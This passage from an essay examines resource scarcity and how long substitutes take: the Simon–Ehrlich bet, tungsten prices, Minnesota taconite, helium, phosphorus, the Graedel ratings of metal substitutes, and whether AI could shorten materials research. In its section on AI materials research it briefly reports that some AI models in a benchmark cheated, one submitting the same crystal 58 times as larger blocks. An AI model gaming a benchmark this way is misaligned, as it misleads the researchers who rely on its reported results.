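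The world is not running out of tungsten, though. In November 2026 the Western price was 3.74 times the Chinese price, according to AZoMining's *Western Tungsten Prices Trade at 3.74 Times China's, MetalMiner Finds* (2026). New mines are opening, and SMM's *One Market, Two Prices* reports that one at Sangdong in South Korea began trial production on September 23. Refining is now the main obstacle, and a new refinery takes two to three years to build, according to SMM's *Global Tungsten Market's Quintuple Dilemma* (2026). Simon would have expected the high price to attract new supply, and so far it has, but buyers still have to wait for the refineries to be built.

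### What Simon and Ehrlich disagreed about

Simon called people "the ultimate resource" because they can find new ways to meet a need. He expected shortages to be temporary. When a price jumped, people would use less, look for new deposits, recycle and invent substitutes, and the material would eventually be cheaper than before the shortage. Measured against wages, metals have become much cheaper, as he predicted, but after adjusting only for inflation, they have mostly just not become more expensive.

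Losing the bet did not persuade Ehrlich. In a reply that the environmental scientist Donella Meadows quotes, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is going well. Ehrlich said he still expected metal prices to rise eventually. He was more worried about the planet's declining ability to absorb the damage people do to it.

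In the mid-1990s Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet. They listed 15 trends they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004, including carbon dioxide in the air, global temperature, the loss of tropical forest and the gap between rich and poor. Simon refused. He said it was like betting on the state of the track when he had predicted that the athletes would run faster. He wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends, but the welfare measures he preferred improved.

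Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), which a friend of Ehrlich's wrote after he died in March 2026, argues that the second bet was the better one. A mining company earns more when copper is scarce, so it has a reason to look for more. Nobody owns or sells a stable climate, so its decline doesn't raise any price that would reward an inventor. Ehrlich later admitted to this friend that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how markets bring commodity prices down.

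The point about unpriced goods is sound, and metal prices were a poor test of Ehrlich's environmental concerns. But his predictions of famines and shortages of ordinary goods also failed. Econlib (2008) observes that Ehrlich predicted mass starvation when he had no money at stake, but much milder things, such as rising inequality, when he did. Simon liked to mention that American air and water were getting cleaner, but as Sabin points out, he overlooked that this happened partly because environmentalists' warnings had led to new laws.

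### What a ten-year price bet says about invention

The price of a metal depends on all four responses to scarcity, as well as on recessions, cartels and export rules. When it falls, the price alone doesn't show whether a chemist invented a replacement or a miner in Brazil found a better deposit. A rise is just as ambiguous. Tungsten's tenfold increase largely reflects trade policy and gives almost no information about how fast engineers could replace the metal.

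Ten years is also a short time in which to measure how invention affects prices. A new design can appear in that time, as the cobalt-free magnet did five years after the price rise of 1978. But BASF needed thirteen years to get from its first attempts at ammonia to a factory, and a factory has to run for some time before it affects the world price. Research begun in 1980 to replace one of Ehrlich's metals would probably have had little effect on prices by September 1990. Simon could therefore win because of inventions made long before the bet, while most of those encouraged by the high prices of 1980 would come too late to affect the result.

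The wager suggests that high metal prices can fall within ten years without a new invention, provided that better deposits and known substitutes are available and demand stops growing. A bet on the speed of invention would be better if it named a use and a date. In 1980, for example, Simon could have bet that by 1990 phone companies would be laying more glass fibre than copper on long-distance routes, although Ehrlich could fairly have objected that the fibre was already ten years old.

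## When has scarcity failed to produce a substitute?

An average lag based on famous cases such as ammonia synthesis, kerosene and synthetic rubber will be too short, because those cases became famous by succeeding. Few people write about materials that never got a replacement, or got one only after half a century. In Minnesota, engineers took 42 years to turn low-grade iron ore from a research project into a lasting industry. Helium still has no full replacement for cooling to the lowest temperatures, and nothing can replace phosphorus in crops.

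### How success stories shorten the average

Suppose ten materials run short in 1900. Substitutes for nine of them arrive after 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 120 years, and the tenth never gets one. A historian writing in 1950 finds six substitutes and calculates an average lag of 20 years. A historian writing in 2025 finds nine, with an average of 42 years. A textbook author with room for three examples might pick the three fastest, which average 10 years.

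The median is more reliable because it can include waits that have not ended. The historian in 1950 knows that four of the ten materials have gone 50 years without a substitute. Whatever happens to those four, the middle of the list lies between 30 and 40 years, so the median is about 35. But this method needs a complete list of shortages, and no such list seems to exist for real materials.

A shortage can end without a substitute, so a long wait for one is not always a failure. Crawford's *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* describes forecasts that coal, oil and copper would run out. Most of them failed because people found more of the resource or got better at extracting it. Carl Bosch, who had built BASF's ammonia plant, later spent enormous sums on making petrol from coal. This made sense only if oil was about to become scarce, but the substitute arrived without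 the expected shortage.

Crawford also mentions the writer Ed Conway, who planned a series of essays on materials the world had used up. Conway stopped after one because he could find hardly any such materials. This is good evidence that the world rarely runs out of a material completely, but it does not show how long buyers had to pay high prices.

### Minnesota's low-grade iron ore

Mining companies began shipping ore from Minnesota's Mesabi Range in 1892. The ore typically contained a little over 50 percent iron, and much of it could go into a blast furnace with little treatment. Billions of tons of taconite, a very hard rock with about 30 percent iron, lay around this ore. Taconite was a new source of iron rather than a substitute for iron, but using taconite required new technology.

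The iron in taconite from the eastern part of the range is magnetic, so a magnet can pull it out of the crushed rock. Thomas Edison spent most of the 1890s trying this with low-grade ore in New Jersey, but could not compete with rich natural ore. Edward Davis of the University of Minnesota began working on taconite in 1913. In 1917 and 1918, crews under the mining engineer Daniel Jackling raised the rock's iron content from 32 to 62.2 percent, according to the Duluth Seaway Port Authority's *The Taconite Breakthrough* (2020). Their product was richer than natural ore but cost too much. A commercial plant opened at Babbitt in June 1922 and closed two years later, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Taconite Mining*.

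Separating the ore with magnets was easier than grinding and drilling the rock. The grains of iron ore are so small that a mill has to grind the rock as fine as talcum powder to free them, and the rock quickly wears out the machinery. Drilling holes for explosives was also difficult until engineers developed a jet of burning kerosene and oxygen that made the rock flake away.

The powder caused another problem, because the blast of air in a furnace would blow it out of the top. One established remedy was to fuse fine ore into lumps by mixing it with coke and burning the coke, but air could hardly get through a bed of powdered taconite. Davis and others instead rolled the damp powder in a drum, where it built up into balls, and baked the balls hard. This step was still causing concern when a commission of Minnesota legislators published its *Report of Legislative Commission on Taxation of Iron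 Ore* (1955). The report described the process as only "nearer to success on a substantial scale", although the Reserve Mining Company was already building a plant for more than $160 million.

Natural ore was also cheap. Minnesota companies spent an average of $1.13 to produce a ton in 1941 and $2.73 in 1953, including royalties but not taxes. A taconite plant cost about $50 for each ton it could produce in a year. Spread over 20 years without interest, the plant alone comes to $2.50 a ton, almost as much as it cost to produce a ton of natural ore in 1953.

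Companies had easier ways to stretch their good ore, such as washing the sand out of poorer deposits. Such treated ore rose from 0.6 percent of Minnesota's production in 1910 to 38 percent in 1953.

Taxes discouraged investment too. Minnesota taxed unmined iron ore every year, assessing it at half its full value, a higher percentage than for any other property. A company that proved its taconite was worth mining could therefore owe tax on rock it would not reach for decades. One geologist's estimate for the commission implies about 133,000 tons of magnetic taconite under each acre. At a valuation of one cent a ton and a local tax rate of 10 percent, the owner would have paid about $66 an acre every year. The Minnesota Legislature's *An act relating to the taxation of taconite* (April 1941) limited this tax to $1 an acre on land that produced little or nothing. Once production began, companies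 would pay a little over five cents on each ton of concentrate, plus the state's existing taxes on mining and royalties.

The Second World War finally got the large companies interested. Minnesota's output of iron ore rose from 15 million tons in 1938 to 70 million in 1942, which used up much of the best ore. The price of Mesabi ore at the lower Great Lakes ports rose from $4.45 a ton in 1943 to $9.90 in 1953, much faster than inflation. Time reported that the federal government also helped by giving the Erie Mining Company an unusually fast tax write-off for the cost of a $298 million taconite project.

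| Date | Taconite |
|---|---|
| Warning | By 1943, in the mining press |
| Start of serious research | 1913 |
| Laboratory proof | 1918 |
| First commercial plant | 1922, closed in 1924 |
| First lasting commercial plant | 1955 |
| Crossover with natural ore in Minnesota | Probably the late 1960s |
| *Lag, research to lasting plant* | 42 years |
| *Lag, warning to lasting plant* | About 12 years |

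Cheap natural ore probably caused most of the delay, because it also kept the research small. For much of the period, Davis worked with a few assistants at a university research station. Once the mining companies built their own laboratories and pilot plants in the 1940s, they solved the remaining problems in about a decade. The tax law probably mattered less. Reserve was founded in 1939, two years before the law passed, and did not open its large plant until 1955, fourteen years after the law passed.

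Even in the 1950s, American steelmakers could have managed without taconite. The commission estimated that ore from Labrador and Quebec could reach several American steelmaking cities for 80 cents to $1.07 a ton less than the price of Great Lakes ore. Manuel's *A Techno-Political-Economic-Legal-Environmental History of the Taconite Industry* argues that Davis's work and Reserve both depended on the claim that natural ore was running out. Minnesota's best ore really was becoming scarce, but this threatened Minnesotans, whose jobs and taxes depended on mining, more than it threatened steelmakers.

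### Helium and phosphorus

Research will not find another liquid that can replace helium for cooling the magnets in most hospital MRI scanners. These magnets are wound from niobium-titanium wire, which conducts electricity without resistance only below about 10 kelvin. Helium boils at 4.2 kelvin, about −269°C, and is the only substance that is liquid below 10 kelvin. Hydrogen, the next coldest liquid, freezes at 14 kelvin.

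Engineers can redesign MRI scanners to use less helium. In 2018 Philips introduced one with a sealed magnet that needs about seven litres of liquid helium, compared with roughly 1,500 in a conventional machine. Other superconductors, which physicists began discovering in 1986, work at much higher temperatures, and some can be cooled with liquid nitrogen at 77 kelvin. They could make liquid helium unnecessary for scanners, but the wire is brittle and expensive, so the remaining obstacle for hospitals is mostly cost.

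Cheap helium also gave people little reason to look for alternatives. In 1996 Congress ordered the US government to sell most of its large stockpile at prices meant to recover what it had spent rather than to reflect scarcity.

Replacing helium is harder at still lower temperatures. Many quantum computers run within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, and their refrigerators use helium-3, a rare form of the gas. Magnetic refrigerators can get almost as cold without helium-3, but they usually remove less heat.

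Phosphorus is a more extreme case because it is part of the plant itself. It is in the backbone of DNA and in ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. In 2010 researchers reported a bacterium that seemed to use arsenic instead, but other teams found that it still needed phosphorus, and *Science* retracted the paper in 2025. Crawford's argument that any resource is just one solution to a problem, and that people can find another, works for lamp oil but not for phosphorus, because nobody can grow wheat without it.

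Phosphorus isn't scarce in the ground, however. Crawford cites estimates that phosphate deposits hold more than 1,000 times what the world uses in a year. About two-thirds of known reserves are in Morocco and Western Sahara, so a shortage is more likely to come from an export ban or a lack of mines than from exhaustion. The world could also use phosphate much more sparingly. Crops often take up only a small part of it in the season when farmers spread it, and much of what people and animals eat ends up in sewage and manure. Recovering phosphate from this waste is possible but usually costs more than mining new rock.

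### Rating the substitutes for 62 metals

Individual cases can't show how common such obstacles are. Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *On the materials basis of modern society*, looked for substitutes for 62 metals and metalloids (elements such as arsenic that resemble metals in some ways). For each one, they identified the uses, usually three to five, that together made up at least 80 percent of its consumption by weight in 2008. They then searched the technical literature and interviewed materials scientists and product designers to find the best substitute for each use.

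They rated each substitute's performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor, and gave these ratings scores of 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. A higher score means that the metal is harder to replace. Their ratings for tungsten show how this works:

| Use of tungsten | Share of use | Best substitute | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting tools and other hard carbides | 50% | Boron nitride | Adequate | 62.5 |
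| Filaments, electrodes and similar products | 15% | Molybdenum | Good | 37.5 |
| Tool steels | 8.5% | Molybdenum | Good | 37.5 |
| Turbine alloys | 8.5% | Nickel and molybdenum alloys | Good | 37.5 |
| Other | 18% | Various | Not rated | – |

Weighting the four rated uses by their shares gives tungsten a score of about 53, near the middle of the scale.

For a dozen of the 62 metals, the substitutes for the main uses were inadequate or did not seem to exist. These included rhenium, rhodium, dysprosium, europium and yttrium. Copper, chromium, manganese and lead also lacked good substitutes, while aluminium and zinc had better ones. None of the 62 had an exemplary substitute in all its major uses, but a metal would fail that test even if engineers could replace it perfectly in four uses and only well in a fifth.

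Expert ratings of this kind have several weaknesses. Graedel and colleagues had to estimate many of the shares, because companies don't publish them. The scores count a drop from good to adequate the same as a drop from adequate to poor, although the second may be the one that stops a factory. Counting uses by weight can leave out vital uses that take little material. The best substitute for a rare earth is often another rare earth, which the same export ban may cut off.

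Graedel and colleagues conclude that price now has little effect on substitution, because often no suitable substitute exists at any price. Their ratings measure only how well substitutes perform, so they can't be used to test this conclusion directly. A designer who rejects an inferior substitute when yttrium sells at the Chinese price might accept it at the higher price outside China.

The ratings also cover only substitutes that existed at the time, not those engineers could develop. Honda introduced a magnet without dysprosium three years after the paper appeared. LEDs, which need far less europium, have since replaced most of the fluorescent lamps that were its main use. Graedel and colleagues mention two earlier examples, the cobalt-free magnet and General Electric's turbine alloys with little or no rhenium. In each case, engineers redesigned the material or product instead of swapping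 one metal for another.

The ratings have been a better guide to the first year or two of a shortage. Yttrium scored badly, and its recent shortage stopped production at some coating companies. But tungsten's price outside China rose sharply despite its middling score.

### Can people always adapt?

Rosenberg's case for optimism in *Innovative responses to materials shortages* does not depend on finding a substitute, because markets have other ways to adapt. Graedel and colleagues rate copper, for example, as having no good substitute in its main uses, and miners must now dig up about 16 times as much rock for each ton as in 1900. Crawford notes that the price has stayed mostly flat because miners have also become about 16 times more efficient. Taconite also fits Rosenberg's argument, because steelmakers could use washed ore and Canadian ore while engineers worked on taconite pellets.

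But Rosenberg's claim is about the long run, which he did not define. Coke's slow spread and the continued use of natural rubber in aircraft tyres are therefore not evidence against it, but the claim cannot help a forecaster who needs a date. He also warned that lessons from highly innovative countries may not apply to countries without the same skills.

Those countries were the main concern of the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon (1995), in *The Ingenuity Gap*. He defined ingenuity as ideas applied to practical problems, both technical ones and social ones such as how to run a market or a school system. Scarcity increases the need for ingenuity, but he thought four things could limit the supply:

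- prices that don't reflect the full cost of using a resource;
- small interest groups that block reforms;
- shortages of money and trained people;
- the limits of science, including its cost and the difficulty of speeding up basic research.

Some societies would then fall behind, and scarcity could make matters worse by setting groups against each other and using up the money for research. Homer-Dixon cites 1980 figures of 45 research scientists and engineers per million people in sub-Saharan Africa and 2,900 per million in developed countries.

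Taconite supports parts of Homer-Dixon's argument. Minnesota had to reform its taxes as well as find a way to make pellets, and the new plants needed hundreds of millions of dollars. Reserve also dumped its waste rock in Lake Superior until 1980, so the price of its pellets didn't reflect the pollution. But Minnesota had the money and the engineers, and 86 percent of its voters approved a further tax change in 1964, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Mesabi Iron Range*. The longest part of the delay came from good ore being cheap and plentiful, which left no urgent need for ingenuity. That cause isn't one of Homer-Dixon's four limits.

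Metals test only part of his argument, because he thought forests, fisheries and soils were harder to replace. Losing an ore body affects little else in nature, while losing a forest can also mean losing soil, steady rivers and fisheries downstream. Such resources, like a stable climate, often have no price, so inventors don't see a price rise when they become scarce. His argument is more convincing for these resources, but he had no way to measure ingenuity, which makes it hard to tell a society that lacked ideas from one that faced an impossible problem.

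*Overcoming Scarcities Through Innovation* (Janne Korhonen, 2018) uses the usual distinction between relative scarcity, where something else could do the job at a price, and absolute scarcity, where nothing could. Korhonen objects that economists often assume substitution will happen even when scarcity is absolute. This reasoning can become circular, because if no substitute appears, an economist can always say that the price hasn't risen enough.

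The distinction works well for taconite, where the scarcity was relative, and for phosphorus, which has no substitute at any price. Helium is harder to classify. No other liquid coolant works at 4 kelvin, so helium's scarcity would be absolute for that purpose. But a hospital that needs an image of a patient's knee can use a magnet that doesn't require liquid helium. Whether scarcity is absolute therefore depends partly on how narrowly one describes the need.

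In one of Korhonen's own cases, scarcity did produce a substitute. In 1945 the Finnish company Outokumpu did not have enough electricity for its copper furnaces. *Explaining the evolution of technologies, firms, and industries* (Korhonen, 2010) describes how its engineers quickly developed a furnace that used heat from burning sulphur, which was already in the ore. *What the necessity mothers* (Korhonen, 2013) reports that the new furnace took another 20 to 30 years to replace older types elsewhere. Korhonen concludes from such cases that necessity leads people to try to invent something but does not guarantee that they will succeed.

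## What set the length of the delay, and could AI shorten it?

British mills replaced most of their American cotton within about a year of the Civil War blockade, but English ironmasters took more than a century to replace charcoal after its price began to rise. Much of the difference depended on whether a working substitute already existed and how long the old material stayed cheap enough to compete. AI already speeds up parts of the research, but it has done much less to shorten the steps between the laboratory and the market.

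### The cases side by side

For kerosene and coke, the warning date is when prices began to rise. A dash means the date does not apply or is uncertain.

| Case | Type of scarcity | Known substitute at the start? | Warning | Serious research | Laboratory proof | First commercial plant | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian cotton in Britain | Embargo | Yes | 1861 | – | – | – | 1862 |
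| Synthetic rubber, United States | Embargo | Yes, Buna S | 1930 | 1906, in Germany | 1929, in Germany | 1942 | 1944 |
| Synthetic rubber, Germany | Embargo | No | 1914 | 1906 | 1929 | 1937 | 1940 |
| Nitrogen by electric arc | Feared depletion, monopoly | Too little of it | 1898 | 1903 | 1903 | 1905 | Early 1920s, all three together |
| Nitrogen as cyanamide | Same | Same | 1898 | 1895 | 1898 | 1907 | Same |
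| Nitrogen as synthetic ammonia | Same | Same | 1898 | 1900 | 1909 | 1913 | Same |
| Kerosene | Demand outgrowing supply | Yes, several | Early 1840s | 1840s | About 1846 | Mid-1850s | By 1860 |
| Coke for iron | Rising cost of local wood | No | Mid-1600s | 1600s | 1709 | 1709 | About 1770–80 |
| Taconite | Depletion | Yes, washed and imported ore | By 1943 | 1913 | 1918 | 1922, then 1955 | Probably late 1960s |
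| Magnet without cobalt | Supply scare | Yes, magnets with less cobalt | 1978 | – | By 1983 | – | – |
| Magnet without dysprosium | Export limits | Yes, induction motors | 2010 | – | By 2016 | 2016 | None |

A known substitute helped most when someone had already produced it in bulk. Britain had long imported Indian cotton, and American companies could copy Buna S, so both countries switched within about two years of losing their usual supply. An embargo alone did not bring a replacement that quickly. The blockade of 1914 cut Germany off from rubber, but no substitute was good enough for tyres, and Germany took 26 years to use more synthetic than natural rubber.

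The price of the old material affected the length of the delay even after the laboratory work was done. Synthetic ammonia, kerosene and synthetic rubber took about 11 to 15 years to go from laboratory proof to crossover. Coke took 60 to 70 years and taconite about 50, because charcoal and natural ore remained competitive. These are only a handful of cases, and most are well known because they succeeded.

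### How long do new technologies usually take?

Studies of technology in general tend to find longer delays. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) covers 13 technologies, including solar panels, nuclear power, mobile phones and cars. It measures the time from roughly the first laboratory test until use reached 20 percent of its highest level. The median was 32 years, and the range was from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car.

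| Group | Median years from invention to first sale | Median years from first sale to widespread use | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement products | 10 | 15 | 27 |
| New kinds of product | 21 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| Electricity generation | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| All 13 technologies | 18 | 18 | 32 |

The medians for the two stages do not add up to the median total because different technologies fall in the middle each time.

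Substitutes for scarce materials most resemble the replacement products, such as LCD televisions and lithium-ion batteries. These reached the market in about half the time that new kinds of product did, but then spread only slightly faster. That would be encouraging for the prospect of AI shortening the delay, since AI should help most with the work before the first sale, but the comparison covers only nine products.

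Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failures, so their figures are too short to predict how long any given research project will take. Their measure also exaggerates some delays. Americans kept buying more cars throughout the twentieth century, so they did not reach 20 percent of the 2014 number until 1954, long after cars had replaced horses.

The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool disputes the idea that such changes must be slow. Elektor's *How Long Will It Take?* describes his ten examples, which took between 1 and 16 years and affected almost a billion people. One is France's switch to nuclear power, which took about a decade. Sovacool timed only the switch, but Gross and colleagues count 39 years for French nuclear power because they start in 1941, when scientists were still inventing the technology.

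*Historical energy transitions* gives less reason for optimism. It found no transition in a single sector that took less than 30 years, though it suggests that price shocks may have helped start some transitions. A reasonable forecast of the delay is a decade when the technology already works elsewhere and about 30 years when it is new.

### Which parts of the delay can anyone shorten?

A delay has roughly six parts, which often overlap: noticing the problem and funding research, finding an idea, testing it, scaling it up, building plants, and winning users.

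Using AI to add more researchers would do little to help people notice a shortage sooner or fund work on it. Crookes published his warning about nitrate, but other experts disagreed with him. Money was often harder to find than information. For example, cheap natural rubber interrupted the research that led to Buna S, and steady funding could have saved some of the lost time. Cheaper research would also help, since companies would risk less money by starting early.

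More minds help most with finding the idea. An AI system that knew about both Ostwald's and Le Châtelier's early work on ammonia might have combined their ideas years before anyone did. But some ideas depend on other discoveries. For example, chemists may have had to understand rubber's structure before they could make a good synthetic version.

Parallel experiments save time when researchers need to find out which of many candidates works. BASF, for example, tested its ammonia catalysts in 24 small reactors at once. Parallel experiments help much less in finding out how long something lasts. BASF's first steel reactors became brittle and burst after 80 hours, and running a hundred side by side would not have revealed the problem much sooner. Engineers can speed up wear by raising the temperature or pressure, but the part may then fail in a way it never would in normal use. Testing a battery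 cell for 1,000 cycles takes five and a half months if each charge and discharge takes four hours.

Scaling up usually has to happen in steps, because each larger version can reveal new problems. Spurgeon, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Born-Qualified*, describe three that often stop a new material:

- The laboratory equipment has no industrial equivalent.
- A recipe that is cheap for a few milligrams becomes too expensive for tons, or needs too much of a rare element, as BASF's osmium catalyst did.
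- The material works alone but does not survive the other steps in making a chip or solar panel.

More minds can avoid some of these problems by considering manufacturing from the beginning, as Spurgeon and colleagues recommend, but not the problems that nobody knows about until a pilot plant is running.

Money, workers and machines shorten construction. BASF started producing ammonia at Leuna eleven months after it began building, but its engineers already had experience from Oppau. AI might supply some of that expertise. Builders would still have to wait for compressors and reactors from other factories, and those factories may be busy, as they were when American rubber and aviation fuel plants needed the same equipment.

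Adoption depends on the price and on what users have to replace. Clever design can help by making the new material work in old machines. Otherwise many buyers wait until their equipment wears out, which takes decades for a power station. Regulations can also cause delay. Gross and colleagues found that efficient gas power stations took only five years to become widespread in Britain once a 15-year European restriction on burning gas for electricity ended. Old equipment would matter less in a very fast-growing economy, because if the amount of equipment doubled every year, at least half of it would be less than a year old.

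### A fifteen-year delay

Suppose it takes 15 years to develop a substitute and get it widely adopted, with 5 years of thinking followed by 4 of experiments, 3 of construction and 3 of adoption. The table shows how the delay changes as each part gets faster.

| | Thinking | Experiments | Construction | Adoption | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10.5 |
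| Experiments ten times as fast too | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.9 |
| Construction and adoption also cut to a year each | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |

Making thinking ten times as fast would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast. If thinking were instant, the process would still take 10 years, or 6 if experiments were instant too. The steps that do not speed up limit the overall speedup, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

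Real projects could be faster or slower than these estimates. Better thinking might let researchers skip half of their experiments, which would reduce the 10.5 years to 8.5. But if one of the four years of experiments is a durability test that nobody can speed up, the 6.9 years become 7.8. The last row is also optimistic for peacetime. Leuna shows that construction can take only a year, but the German government badly needed the product and was willing to pay for it.

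### What has AI done in materials research?

Researchers predict a new material by calculating that its atoms would form a stable structure with useful properties. Somebody then has to make a sample, and later work out how to manufacture the material by the ton. By late 2026, AI had helped most with prediction, and substantially with making samples.

In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted hundreds of thousands of new crystals. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the candidates were new, credible and useful all at once, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) warns that most AI models that generate crystal structures still produce physically impossible ones, even after training on very large datasets.

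More recent models are better at finding plausible structures but often cannot provide a workable way to make them. For its *Material Discovery Bench*, the start-up Discovered Materials asked seven AI models for electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which could help cool stacked computer chips. The models proposed more than 500 new materials that passed a computer check for stability, but only one had a plausible recipe. The start-up is trying to make that material.

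An AI graded the recipes using specialists' criteria, and some of its grades may be wrong. Some models also cheated. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same crystal 58 times by describing larger and larger blocks of it.

Researchers are working on the recipe problem too. In August 2026, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced an AI-assisted model that predicts in minutes which compounds, including unwanted ones, will form as certain solids heat up (Nordqvist, *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes*, 2026). Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes AI agents that run complex simulations from start to finish.

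Some AI-assisted searches for magnets and catalysts are at an early stage. Ames National Laboratory is combining AI with physics to look for permanent magnets that contain no rare earths, according to AZoM's *Securing America’s Critical Mineral Supply Through Physics-Informed AI* (2026). In October the US Department of Energy funded a project that uses AI to study and improve catalysts for making fuels and chemicals, according to Caltech's *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026).

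Robots can now make and test samples day and night. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, they mix powders, bake them and X-ray the results. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the laboratory runs rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams overnight, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it remotely.

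The A-Lab's best-known project made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days, about two a day. The team originally reported 40 successes, but other scientists questioned its automated X-ray analysis, and a 2026 correction classified four of the results as inconclusive. The correction also described the materials as new to the system that had predicted them, not necessarily new to science.

Xu and colleagues explain why a fast laboratory can produce doubtful results. A low reading may mean the material does not work, a robot added too little of an ingredient, or the instrument has drifted. Common laboratory pipettes, for example, become inaccurate with thick liquids. An independent check, such as weighing the liquid, can show what went wrong, but it adds a step.

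AI systems have also started choosing the experiments. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, had AI agents grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The agents tested conditions they predicted would fail as well as ones they predicted would work. After 18 experiments, they found that the best films grew between 650 and 690°C. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), AI agents worked with robots to make solid battery conductors, using 19 metals across the project.

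Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes a team that selected six compounds from an AI system's predictions and reported one new crystal, containing calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. The crystal would help little in a shortage, because ruthenium is one of the rarest metals on Earth.

**Manufactured at scale.** It is harder to tell how many AI-designed materials have reached factories, partly because companies often keep their recipes secret. Spurgeon and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 workshop of specialists, say that researchers can now discover energy materials 10 to 100 times as fast as before, but that the time from laboratory to market has not fallen in proportion.

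Lithium-sulphur batteries are one example of what can go wrong. In theory they could hold 5 to 10 times as much charge as lithium-ion batteries, and early research concentrated on this figure. But most tests ran small cells for only 50 to 200 cycles, although capacity loss speeds up after 100. The real advantage was about twofold. A faster search for materials with a high theoretical capacity would not have prevented this mistake.

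Few new products have come from AI so far, but too little time has passed for this to be strong evidence that AI can't shorten the delay. Honda's magnet without dysprosium reached the market six years after China cut its export quota, and it belonged to a family of magnets that companies already made. A material that the A-Lab first made in 2023 could be developed just as quickly and still not be on sale in 2026. Even if AI had halved the usual delay, few products would be on sale yet.

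### Could AI remove most of the delay?

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Forethought estimates that this would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and researchers duplicating each other's work. Even on conservative assumptions, it expects research effort to grow about ten-millionfold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

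Forethought accepts that slow experiments and a lack of laboratory equipment and pilot plants would slow progress. But it expects researchers to replace some experiments with simulations, learn more from existing data, and plan the remaining experiments very carefully. People, and later robots, could also run many more experiments at once. To allow for the physical limits, Forethought multiplies its estimate of the necessary increase in research effort by ten, and the result is still far below the increase it expects.

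It also argues that progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computing could make up for slow ones elsewhere. This may be true of technology as a whole, but advances in mathematics do not help a manufacturer that has run out of the yttrium it needs to coat turbine blades.

Some investors and companies are optimistic about AI for materials. Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery* interviews Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a co-founder of Periodic Labs, who is more optimistic than he was a year earlier because AI has become better at physics and laboratory robots have improved. IO+'s *45 companies are collaborating on an AI network for new materials* reports that more than 45 organisations have joined a network that links AI design to laboratories. MIT News quotes David Rotman of MIT Technology Review, who thinks companies like these could cut discovery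 from decades to a few years or less if they succeed. His estimate covers only discovery, and most of the work of building factories comes afterwards.

The case for physical limits starts with the time and money it takes to test an idea. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that a computer can often check an answer in mathematics with very little computation, so AI can try huge numbers of them. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and it may settle only part of the question. *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications* (2026) notes that making and testing new materials also remains a bottleneck, and that new materials have often taken 20 years or more.

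*The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies underestimate the need for experimental data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, could learn from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. The essay also says no new material seems to have come from GNoME.

Money could overcome some of these limits. Discovered Materials says that making a thin film takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars. If each attempt took five hours and cost $300, trying all 500 of its predicted materials ten times would cost $1.5 million. One machine would need almost three years, but 30 machines could finish in five weeks. A large company could afford that, so the number of experiments is unlikely to be a lasting obstacle when the material is valuable enough. Durability tests and pilot plants are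 harder to speed up this way.

The disagreement is largely about another elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace physical work. If it is above 1, enough thinking can make up for a limited number of laboratories, but if it is below 1, the laboratories limit progress no matter how many AI researchers there are. The elasticity is probably high when researchers are choosing the next compound to test, because a good calculation can replace an experiment, and probably low when they need to know whether a reactor wall will last ten years.

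AI will therefore probably remove most of the thinking time and much of the routine testing, leaving physical steps as the largest part of the delay. In the fifteen-year example, this would cut the total by about half. Cutting it to three years would also require much faster construction and customers ready to switch.

AI could save more time if people used it before a shortage began. Cheap research would let companies or governments develop substitutes for dozens of metals in advance. A sudden loss of supply would then be more like the American rubber shortage of 1942 than the German one of 1914, and the delay might be about two years. But someone would have to pay for pilot plants as well as research to avoid delays like the one American companies had with butadiene.

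## How much would scarcity slow an AI-directed expansion?

Damon Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would hardly slow an economy run by AI and robots. If such an economy could double every ten and a half months, poorer ores would add about eight days to each doubling. Giving up oil, gas and coal would add perhaps six to eight months.

These figures assume that new mines open on time. If the use of a material doubles every year while its supply stays flat, using it four times as efficiently delays a shortage by only two years, and most new substitutes have taken much longer to develop.

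### How fast could robots multiply?

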